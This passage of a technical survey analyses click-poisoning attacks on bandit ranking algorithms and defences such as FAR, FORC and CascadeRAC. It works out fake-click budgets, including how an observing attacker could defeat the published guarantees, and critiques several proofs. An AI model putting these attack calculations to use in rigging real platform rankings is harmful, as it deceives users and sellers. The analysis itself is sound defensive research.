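Wang and colleagues tested list poisoning and attack-then-quit with 50 items and five places, averaging results over ten runs. On synthetic data, attack-then-quit made BatchRank and TopRank put the target in first place in almost every round. List poisoning was slower. Under the position-based model, it took almost 500 rounds to make TopRank treat the target as the best item, and around 60,000 for BatchRank.

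Their MovieLens results are in an appendix and follow the same pattern. List poisoning took more swaps against CascadeUCB1 and PBM-UCB than against the other algorithms, which fits the earlier estimate that the number of swaps is very large when the learner explores a lot.

Wang and colleagues also tried two simple click attacks on synthetic data, each lasting about 2,000 rounds. The first deleted all clicks on items other than the target, and the second added a click on the target whenever it was in the list. Neither captured CascadeUCB1, CascadeKL-UCB or PBM-UCB, probably for the same reason that attack-then-quit fails against UCB algorithms.

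### If users don't follow the click model

None of the three teams tested an attack when users behave differently from what the algorithm assumes. Wang and colleagues ran BatchRank and TopRank under both click models, but those algorithms work under either one. The team notes that algorithms built for one click model are ineffective under another, so a mismatch could lead to poor rankings even without an attacker.

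The running example shows how much the click model could matter for the blind attack. Suppose CascadeUCB1 serves users who follow the position-based model and look at the first, second and third places with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. When film 10 is in third place, most users never look at it, but CascadeUCB1 still records a rejection if they click nothing. The film's recorded click rate therefore moves towards 0.3 × 0.082, or about 0.025, far below the threshold of 0.08.

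By the index formula, film 10 would lose its place at about round 25,000, compared with round 2.9 million if users followed the cascade model. If the looking probabilities were flatter, at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, it would last until about round 320,000, still short of the horizon. A group that expected the steeper probabilities could lower its threshold to 0.02, but it would then need about 167,000 fake rounds, a third of the horizon.

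The observing attacker is less exposed to this problem because it works from the clicks the algorithm records. It would still have to delete more clicks, since its protected items would also look less attractive. These are calculations that a simulation with the wrong click model could easily check.

### Attacks on logged clicks

Search engines and news sites have released logs of real clicks, which researchers regularly use to test ranking algorithms without an attacker. *Offline Evaluation of Ranking Policies with Click Models* (2018) describes a log from the Russian search engine Yandex with more than 167 million queries. Each record contains the query, the day, the ten results displayed and whether the user clicked each one.

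A log like this can't simply replace the simulated users, because it records clicks only on the lists that the search engine showed, and an algorithm under attack would show different ones. Researchers therefore usually fit a click model to the log and generate new clicks from it. *Cascading Non-Stationary Bandits* (2019) did this with a cascade model for 100 frequent Yandex queries. *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models*, which introduced BatchRank, fitted a cascade model and a position-based model to each of 60 queries and ran every algorithm under both. Adding an attacker to the second experiment would test the mismatch described above with click rates from real search results.

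In the BatchRank tests, the algorithm only reordered the ten most attractive results for each query, because a real search engine wouldn't let it experiment with poor ones. In this more realistic setup, an attacker could promote only items that are already good, so the platform would lose less than in the film example.

Researchers sometimes alter logged click rates as well. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Piecewise-Stationary Cascading Bandits* (2019) used clicks on Yahoo! news articles but multiplied every click rate by ten to make the experiment less trivial. This scaling is harmless when comparing learning algorithms, but in an attack test it would make the first phase of the blind attack about 100 times shorter.

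The closest test of an attack on logged clicks seems to be *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (2018), which used Yahoo! front-page clicks from the first ten days of May 2009. The algorithm chose one article for each user based on the user's characteristics. The attacker flipped recorded clicks and non-clicks in the algorithm's past data so that a particular user would see a target article. The attack succeeded for all three users tested.

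The size of the changes relative to the original rewards was 0.572, 0.189 and 0.275. These ratios are large partly because most of the original rewards were zero. The attacker edited a fixed batch of past data, with no ranked list and no later learning from genuine users. The experiment shows that real click data can be poisoned, but not how the number of changes would grow with the horizon.

### Playlists and paid clicks

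The playlist study by Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner (2024), which Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite, comes closer to real platforms. It supports the idea that ordinary users could coordinate to influence a recommender. But the users' input is the order of songs in playlists they made themselves. The study has no algorithm that shows a list of K items, records clicks and updates its estimates over T rounds, so it can't measure how many fake clicks it would take to capture one.

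The other evidence concerns online shops. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 *Wall Street Journal* report on how sellers trick Amazon to increase their sales, and a 2019 BuzzFeed report on sellers who pay 10,000 dollars a month to reach the top. These reports suggest that some sellers think manipulation is worth a lot of money. To estimate the kind of budget the theorems describe, we would also need to know how many false events the money bought, how many genuine sessions took place, and how long the product stayed near the top. Amazon doesn't publish its ranking algorithm, so outsiders can't tell whether it learns from clicks in the way CascadeUCB1 does.

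With a monthly fee, the total cost grows in proportion to time, which might seem to contradict a logarithmic budget. The fee may only reflect how such services charge their customers, but it would also fit the earlier calculations, in which new products and changing tastes end a capture and the attacker has to start again.

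## How far can a ranking algorithm raise the price of manipulation?

The attacks described so far are cheap partly because the algorithms treat every click as genuine. Some newer ranking algorithms make allowance for false feedback, and their regret bounds include the corruption level C. Suppose an algorithm's regret is at most A log T + BC, where A and B don't depend on T, and a successful attack costs the platform at least c clicks per round on average. Then

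$$cT\le R(T),$$

$$R(T)\le A\log T+BC,$$

$$C\ge\frac{cT-A\log T}{B}.$$

The logarithm becomes negligible as T grows, so the attacker's budget has to grow in proportion to T. If the bound also multiplies C by log T, the budget still has to grow like T/log T.

Even a good guarantee makes little difference until the horizon is long. For the ten films, capture takes 0.281 clicks per round. Suppose B is 10 and A log T is the same as in the bound for CascadeUCB1, or 18,600 at 500,000 rounds. The attacker would then need a C of at least 12,200, only slightly more than the 11,265 fake rounds of the blind attack. At five million rounds, the attacker would need a C of about 138,500, while the blind attack on CascadeUCB1 would take about 13,200 fake rounds.

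### Wider margins of error

*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) considers a shop that ranks all L of its products for every customer. Customers follow the cascade model, except that they may also give up after any product they don't want, and the shop sees where they stop. F of the T customers are fake. The paper includes a forerunner of the blind attack, for two products and UCB. The fake users click nothing for 2 log² T sessions and then click only the worse product for another 2 log² T, which is about 690 sessions in total when T is 500,000.

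Their first defence, Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR), needs F as an input. It compares products in pairs, as TopRank does. If product $i$ has $\eta_i$ looks and an average click rate of $r_i$, FAR records that product $j$ is better than product $i$ once

$$r_i+\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{\eta_i}}+\frac{F}{\eta_i}\;\le\;r_j-\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{\eta_j}}-\frac{F}{\eta_j},\qquad \ell=\log(2L^2T^2).$$

The square roots allow for chance and the terms with F allow for manipulation, because F fake users can move an average over η looks by at most F/η. With high probability, FAR therefore never records a false preference. When it has no preference between two products, it ranks the one with fewer looks higher, so a product that fake users have pushed down gets tested again.

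The regret of FAR is at most

$$F+1+\sum_{j<i}\max\left\{\frac{128\log(\sqrt2\,LT)}{\Delta_{j,i}},\;8F\right\},$$

where the sum covers all pairs of products and $\Delta_{j,i}$ is the gap between their click rates. For fixed gaps, this is of order log T plus L²F, so forcing linear regret takes a number of fake users proportional to T. The constants are large. For the ten films and 500,000 rounds, the logarithmic terms alone add up to about 4.1 million lost clicks, eight times the number of rounds.

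FAR's caution also slows it down when nobody attacks. With F set to zero, it needs about 2,000 looks at each of films 1 and 10 before it ranks film 1 higher, compared with about 103,000 when F is set to 11,265, whether or not there are any fake users. Golrezaei and colleagues suggest that a platform could estimate the total number of fake users from past data even if it can't identify them individually.

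### Learners that run at different speeds

If the platform can't estimate F, the number of fake users, it can run several learners side by side. Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC), the second algorithm of Golrezaei and colleagues, runs log₂ T of them, which is about 19 for 500,000 rounds. In each round it picks learner ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. A learner with ℓ at or above log₂ F is picked so rarely that it meets at most one fake user on average. In the ten-film example, it meets no more than about 27 with high probability, so a small fixed allowance is enough to protect it.

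The slow learners pass their conclusions to the faster ones. If this produces a contradiction, such as two products each ranked above the other, FORC discards the faster learner's conclusions. The fast learners also pass their data up to the slow ones, with a small weight, so that the slow ones don't have to start from nothing. The regret is

$$O\Big(\big(L^2F+\log T\big)\sum_{j<i}\frac{\log(LT)}{\Delta_{j,i}}\Big).$$

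Here F multiplies log T, so the attacker needs at least on the order of T/log T fake users. In simulations with synthetic data, FORC lost fewer clicks than FAR, even though FAR was given F.

Xie and colleagues adapted the idea to a list of K places. Their basic learner keeps a separate list of candidates for each place. It drops an item from the candidates for place k once k other items have lower limits above the item's upper limit, and it never takes the item back. Their CascadeRKC, for a known C, runs a fast learner and a slow one. The slow learner, which runs in a random 1/C of the rounds, has wider margins and should meet only a handful of false rounds. When it drops an item, the fast learner has to drop it too. CascadeRAC, for an unknown C, uses log T learners, as FORC does. The bound for CascadeRKC is

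$$O\Big(\sum_{a>K}\frac{K\,L\,C\,\log^2(LT/\delta)}{\Delta_a}\Big),$$

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The bound for CascadeRAC has the same factor in front of C, plus a term of order log² T that remains when C is zero. Xie and colleagues describe both algorithms as having logarithmic regret when nobody attacks, but their theorems give log² T.

The weakness of this design is that a learner that gets few fake users also gets few genuine ones. Suppose fake users click film 10 whenever they see it and click nothing else. With δ = 0.1, the fast learner in CascadeRKC drops every other film from first place after about 80 looks at each, or about 300 fake sessions. The slow learner then has to correct the mistake. By the formula for its margins, it needs about 1,800 looks at each film to establish that film 1 is better than film 10, which takes at least 6,000 of its own rounds. If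 C is 300, it gets about 1,700 rounds out of 500,000, so film 10 would keep first place until about round two million.

FORC has the same problem. Against 11,265 fake users, the fastest learner guaranteed to be safe is number 14, which runs in about 30 of 500,000 rounds.

Xie and colleagues tested their algorithms on 500 synthetic items, with five places in the ranking and a million rounds. The attacker chose the least attractive item as the target and deleted clicks on all the others, either in the first 10,000 rounds of every 100,000 ("periodic") or in the first 100,000 rounds ("early"). They repeated the test on MovieLens with two million rounds, the first 200,000 of them under attack. The table gives the regret for their two algorithms and two of the four rivals they tested. RBA is an older ranking algorithm designed for click rates that may change arbitrarily.

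| Test | CascadeRKC | CascadeRAC | CascadeUCB1 | RBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic items, periodic attack | 2,499 | 4,930 | 23,290 | 31,318 |
| Synthetic items, early attack | 68,876 | 72,468 | 134,457 | 81,415 |
| MovieLens, periodic attack | 4,246 | 51,246 | 208,507 | 89,039 |
| MovieLens, early attack | 24,327 | 66,342 | 114,811 | 92,246 |

The robust algorithms did best in every test, but the slow learner can hardly have been the reason. If Xie and colleagues set C to the number of false rounds, 100,000, the slow learner ran only about ten times in a million rounds. They attribute the result in the periodic case to the algorithms never taking back an item they have dropped. After 90,000 honest rounds, the algorithms had dropped most of the bad items, so later attacks came too late. The early attack did much more damage, and under it the robust algorithms still had half the regret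 of CascadeUCB1 on the synthetic data.

Neither attack was a serious attempt at capture. Zuo and colleagues found that deleting clicks on everything except one item fails to capture a whole list, and the early attack resembles the blind attack without its second phase. An attacker who added clicks on the chosen items could make the fast learner permanently drop the best items.

Xie and colleagues also tested the deletion attack with false feedback in 5%, 20% and 50% of the rounds. Their algorithms had lower regret than the others each time.

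### Averages that resist false clicks

Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, change how the algorithm calculates an item's click rate. They split the item's looks at random into blocks, and each block takes a majority vote, which is 1 if more than half of its looks ended in a click and 0 otherwise. The algorithm averages the votes and converts the result back into a click rate. For a block of $b$ looks at an item with click rate $p$, the chance of a vote of 1 is

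$$q_b(p)=\sum_{r=(b+1)/2}^{b}\binom br p^r(1-p)^{b-r},$$

so the algorithm looks for the $p$ at which $q_b(p)$ equals the average vote. A few false clicks scattered across the blocks should rarely change a vote.

The version for a known C begins by listing each item 10C times. For an unknown C, the full algorithm, M²UCB-V, runs copies of this version with guesses of 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and drops the copies that perform badly. Ghaffari and colleagues give its regret, in the notation used here, as

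$$O\Big(LC+\frac{L\log T}{\Delta}\Big),$$

where Δ is the smallest gap between a good item and a bad one. This would be the best result so far, since C appears without a logarithm and the regret is logarithmic if nobody attacks.

The proof doesn't support the bound, for two reasons. One is that items with low click rates almost never win a majority vote. The proof uses blocks of at least 15 log s looks, where s is the item's total number of looks. After 10,000 looks at film 1, a block has about 139 looks, and the chance that more than half of them end in a click is about 1 in 30,000. With about 70 blocks, all the votes are almost certainly 0. The same is true for film 10, so the algorithm can't tell the films apart. This problem appears in the proof as a factor of $1/q_b'$, the inverse of the slope of $q_b$. Ghaffari and colleagues treat this factor as a constant, but for film 1 it is about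 6,000 at 500,000 rounds and grows like a power of T.

The other reason is that the proof wrongly assumes a block's vote is unaffected as long as more than half of its looks are genuine. If 55% of users click an item and an attacker turns two fifths of the looks in a block into non-clicks, the vote will usually be 0 even though most of the looks are genuine.

Ghaffari and colleagues also adapted BARBAR, an algorithm for a single place that Gupta and colleagues published in 2019. BARBAR works in increasingly long stages. In each stage it chooses items at random, giving lower probability to those that looked bad in the previous stage, and estimates the click rates from scratch. False feedback therefore loses its influence over time. The paper sketches a proof that the adapted version, CascadeCBARBAR, has a regret of $O(KC+K^2L\log^2T/\Delta)$.

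The tests used 529 Philadelphia restaurants from Yelp, 500 films from MovieLens and 500 artists from the music site LastFM, with ten places in each ranking and 40,000 rounds. The attacker reversed all the observed feedback in the first rounds, up to 25% of the total. With false feedback in 5% to 25% of the rounds, M²UCB-V had the lowest regret on Yelp and MovieLens. On LastFM it was best up to 15%, and CascadeRAC was slightly better from 20%. In one representative set of runs, the regret of M²UCB-V was 91.6% lower than that of CascadeRAC and 98.4% lower than that of CascadeCBARBAR, which recovered slowly because it updates its estimates only at the end of a stage. Without an attack, CascadeRAC performed worst.

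These results don't confirm the theorem, because it guarantees nothing at this scale. The experiment had 529 restaurants and 40,000 rounds, with false feedback in 5% of the rounds, so C is 2,000 and LC is over a million, far more than the number of rounds. The click rates were probably also much higher than those in shop logs, because Ghaffari and colleagues converted average ratings into click rates with a sigmoid function, which gives at least one half for any positive number. Majority votes work best for rates near one half.

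The table summarises the guarantees as published. It treats the gaps between click rates as fixed and leaves out constants.

| Algorithm | C known in advance? | Regret without an attack | Factor multiplying C | Budget for linear regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | yes | L² log T | L² | T |
| FORC | no | L² log² T | L⁴ log T | T / log T |
| CascadeRKC | yes | KL² log² T | KL² log² T | T / log² T |
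| CascadeRAC | no | KL log² T | KL² log² T | T / log² T |
| CascadeCBARBAR | no | K²L log² T | K | T |
| M²UCB-V | no | L log T | L | T |

### Attackers who decide after seeing the list

An earlier result shows that an attacker who sees the list and the clicks needs at most a multiple of the algorithm's regret, which is about log T or log² T for these algorithms. This contradicts the linear budgets in the table unless the guarantees exclude such an attacker.

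Xie and colleagues don't exclude this attacker. Their model has an observing attacker, and C counts only the rounds that this attacker alters. Their theorem for CascadeRAC then can't be true, as the following attack shows:

1. The attacker protects K items, at least one of them outside the best K. Whenever the list contains any other item, the attacker reports the click that would have happened if nobody liked the unprotected items.
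2. CascadeRAC receives exactly the data that honest users would produce if the unprotected items had click rates of zero. By its guarantee for honest data, it lists those items in only O(log² T) rounds, so C is O(log² T).
3. In all the other rounds the platform shows the protected list and loses a fixed number of clicks, so regret is linear. But with this C, the theorem limits regret to O(log⁴ T).

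The mistake is in the lemma meant to protect the slow learner. The lemma assumes that false feedback reaches this learner only by chance, in 1/C of the false rounds. But an attacker who sees the list can often tell which learner produced it, because a list containing an item that the fast learner has dropped must come from the slow one. The attacker can then falsify the feedback every time the slow learner runs and do nothing in most other rounds.

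Ghaffari and colleagues also describe an attacker who sees the list, but their proof assumes one who chooses the false entries in advance.

Rangi and colleagues call an attacker weak if it must choose its changes before the algorithm picks an item, and strong if it can choose afterwards. They cite BARBAR as an algorithm that a weak attacker can defeat only with a budget proportional to T. For strong attackers, they cite an algorithm by Bogunovic and colleagues whose regret is of order √T + C log T if the attacker's budget C is known, with an added C² term if it is not. That term reaches T when C is √T, so the guarantee for an unknown C protects only against budgets below about √T. The algorithm's regret without an attack is also of order √T, which fits the rule that a strong attacker needs a budget of at most a multiple of that regret.

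A platform can therefore force an observing attacker to fake more clicks only by learning more slowly, unless it has a source of feedback that the attacker can't touch. FAR lets the platform choose this trade-off by setting F. Its margins hold even against an attacker who sees everything, as long as the attacker changes no more than F rounds. If the platform sets F to √T, the attacker has to change on the order of √T rounds, and the platform's regret is also of that order, even when all users are honest.

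The blind group of fake users is a weak attacker because its members decide which sessions to fake before they know what the algorithm will show. FORC's protection depends only on that decision, not on what the fake users click, so it applies to them. A platform mainly worried about fake accounts can therefore hope that the number of fake clicks needed to capture its ranking will grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds, but only over much more than 500,000 rounds.

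### Checking a small share of the feedback

Rangi and colleagues propose giving the algorithm feedback that the attacker can't alter. In any round, the algorithm can obtain, at a cost, a verified observation of what the user really did. They study a single ranking position and an attacker with an unlimited budget.

Their simplest method, Secure-ETC, verifies every observation while it looks for the best item. Once the chance of a wrong choice is below 1/T, it stops searching and shows the winner in all remaining rounds. False feedback after that point has no effect because the algorithm no longer uses feedback. The regret is $O(\sum_a\log T/\Delta_a)$ and the expected number of verifications is $O(\sum_a\log T/\Delta_a^2)$, where the sums cover all items except the best. For the ten films and one place, the second sum is about 2,900, or 0.6% of 500,000 rounds, before any constant factor.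 A second method, Secure-UCB, achieves the same orders of regret and verifications without a separate search phase.

About this many verifications are also provably necessary. If an algorithm uses fewer than a fixed multiple of $(\log T)^{1-\epsilon}$ verifications, for some ε between 0 and 1, some attack makes its regret grow faster than log T. An attacker with an unlimited budget can make all unverified feedback useless, so the algorithm has to rely on verified observations alone to tell the items apart, and that takes on the order of log T of them.

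These results assume that the gaps between items stay fixed as T grows. If the gaps can be arbitrarily small, any algorithm with N verifications loses at least a constant multiple of $T\sqrt{L/N}$ clicks on some problem. If each verification counts as one lost click, the total loss is at least of order $T^{2/3}$. When both C and the number of verifications are limited, the algorithm Secure-BARBAR has a regret of about the smaller of C and $T/\sqrt N$, ignoring logarithms and the number of items. This bound holds only for weak attackers, and the version for strong attackers requires C as an input.

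Filling a list would take more verification than filling a single place. By the same formula, separating films 1, 2 and 3 from the other seven would take about 28,000 verified looks at the seven weaker films, mostly because film 4 is so close to film 3. With three places per session, that means at least 9,000 sessions, nearly as many as the blind attack would fake. An algorithm that stopped searching and always showed the winners would miss new items and changes in taste, so a real platform would have to keep verifying.

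Rangi and colleagues mention secure channels and audits as ways to get trusted clicks. A secure channel stops an attacker who alters clicks on their way to the algorithm, but a fake account's clicks would pass through it unchanged. To defend against fake accounts, the platform needs clicks from people it trusts.

A purchase is harder to fake than a click, but it only confirms that someone wanted an item. The blind attack works mainly through false rejections, so the platform would need trusted non-clicks too. To get them, it could count only sessions from long-standing customers with a record of payments, or recruit a panel of users. Either group's tastes may differ from those of ordinary users, but the theorems assume that verified observations come from the same population. A small bias that affects all items equally would be harmless, because the algorithm only needs the order of the items.

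### Filters, accidental errors and position-based lists

Platforms also try to filter out fake activity before an algorithm learns from it. Ghaffari and colleagues cite an analysis in which Yelp's filter flagged about 16% of reviews. The simplest form of the blind attack on CascadeUCB1 would be easy to spot because it begins with 10,260 sessions in a row without a click. Genuine users leave a mixed list of the ten films without a click in about 63% of sessions, so even 30 such sessions in a row have a chance of about one in a million. The fake users could hide by clicking now and then, but they would then need a longer first phase. The attack may also be harder to spot on a new ranker, because the platform may not yet know the normal click rate.

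If a filter catches a fixed share of fake sessions, the number the group needs is multiplied by a constant but still grows in proportion to log T. A filter that removes nine in ten, for example, means the group needs ten times as many. The group would also be unable to keep track of the attack, because its members couldn't tell which of their sessions had counted.

*Cascading Bandits with Noisy Observations* (Kaluguri and Karamchandani, 2026) studies accidental false feedback, in a cascade where each signal may be wrong at random. A false positive makes an unattractive item look attractive, and a false negative does the opposite. The algorithm checks every positive signal against the truth, which gives it a form of verified feedback for positives only.

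If there are no false positives, or if the error rates are the same for every item, ranking items by how often they give a positive signal is still correct, and regret is $O((L-K)\log T)$, the best possible growth rate. Equal error rates shrink all the gaps between items by the same factor. With 5% false positives and 20% false negatives, each gap shrinks to 75% of its true size, and a UCB algorithm needs about 1.8 times as many observations to detect it. If the false positive rate varies between items, no score for individual items identifies the best list in general, so the algorithm has to compare combinations of items, and its regret is $O(LK\log T)$. Random errors at fixed rates leave regret logarithmic, but an attacker can concentrate the same number of errors on the early rounds and the best items.

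All the robust algorithms for lists described here assume some form of the cascade model. The version used by Golrezaei and colleagues lets users leave early, but the shop has to see where they stop. Xie and colleagues leave position-based models to future work. PBM-UCB could probably use FAR's wider margins, but they would be much wider for items in low places. If users look at first place with probability 0.9 and third place with probability 0.3, ten false clicks in a thousand showings raise the estimated attraction by 0.011 in first place and by 0.033 in third.
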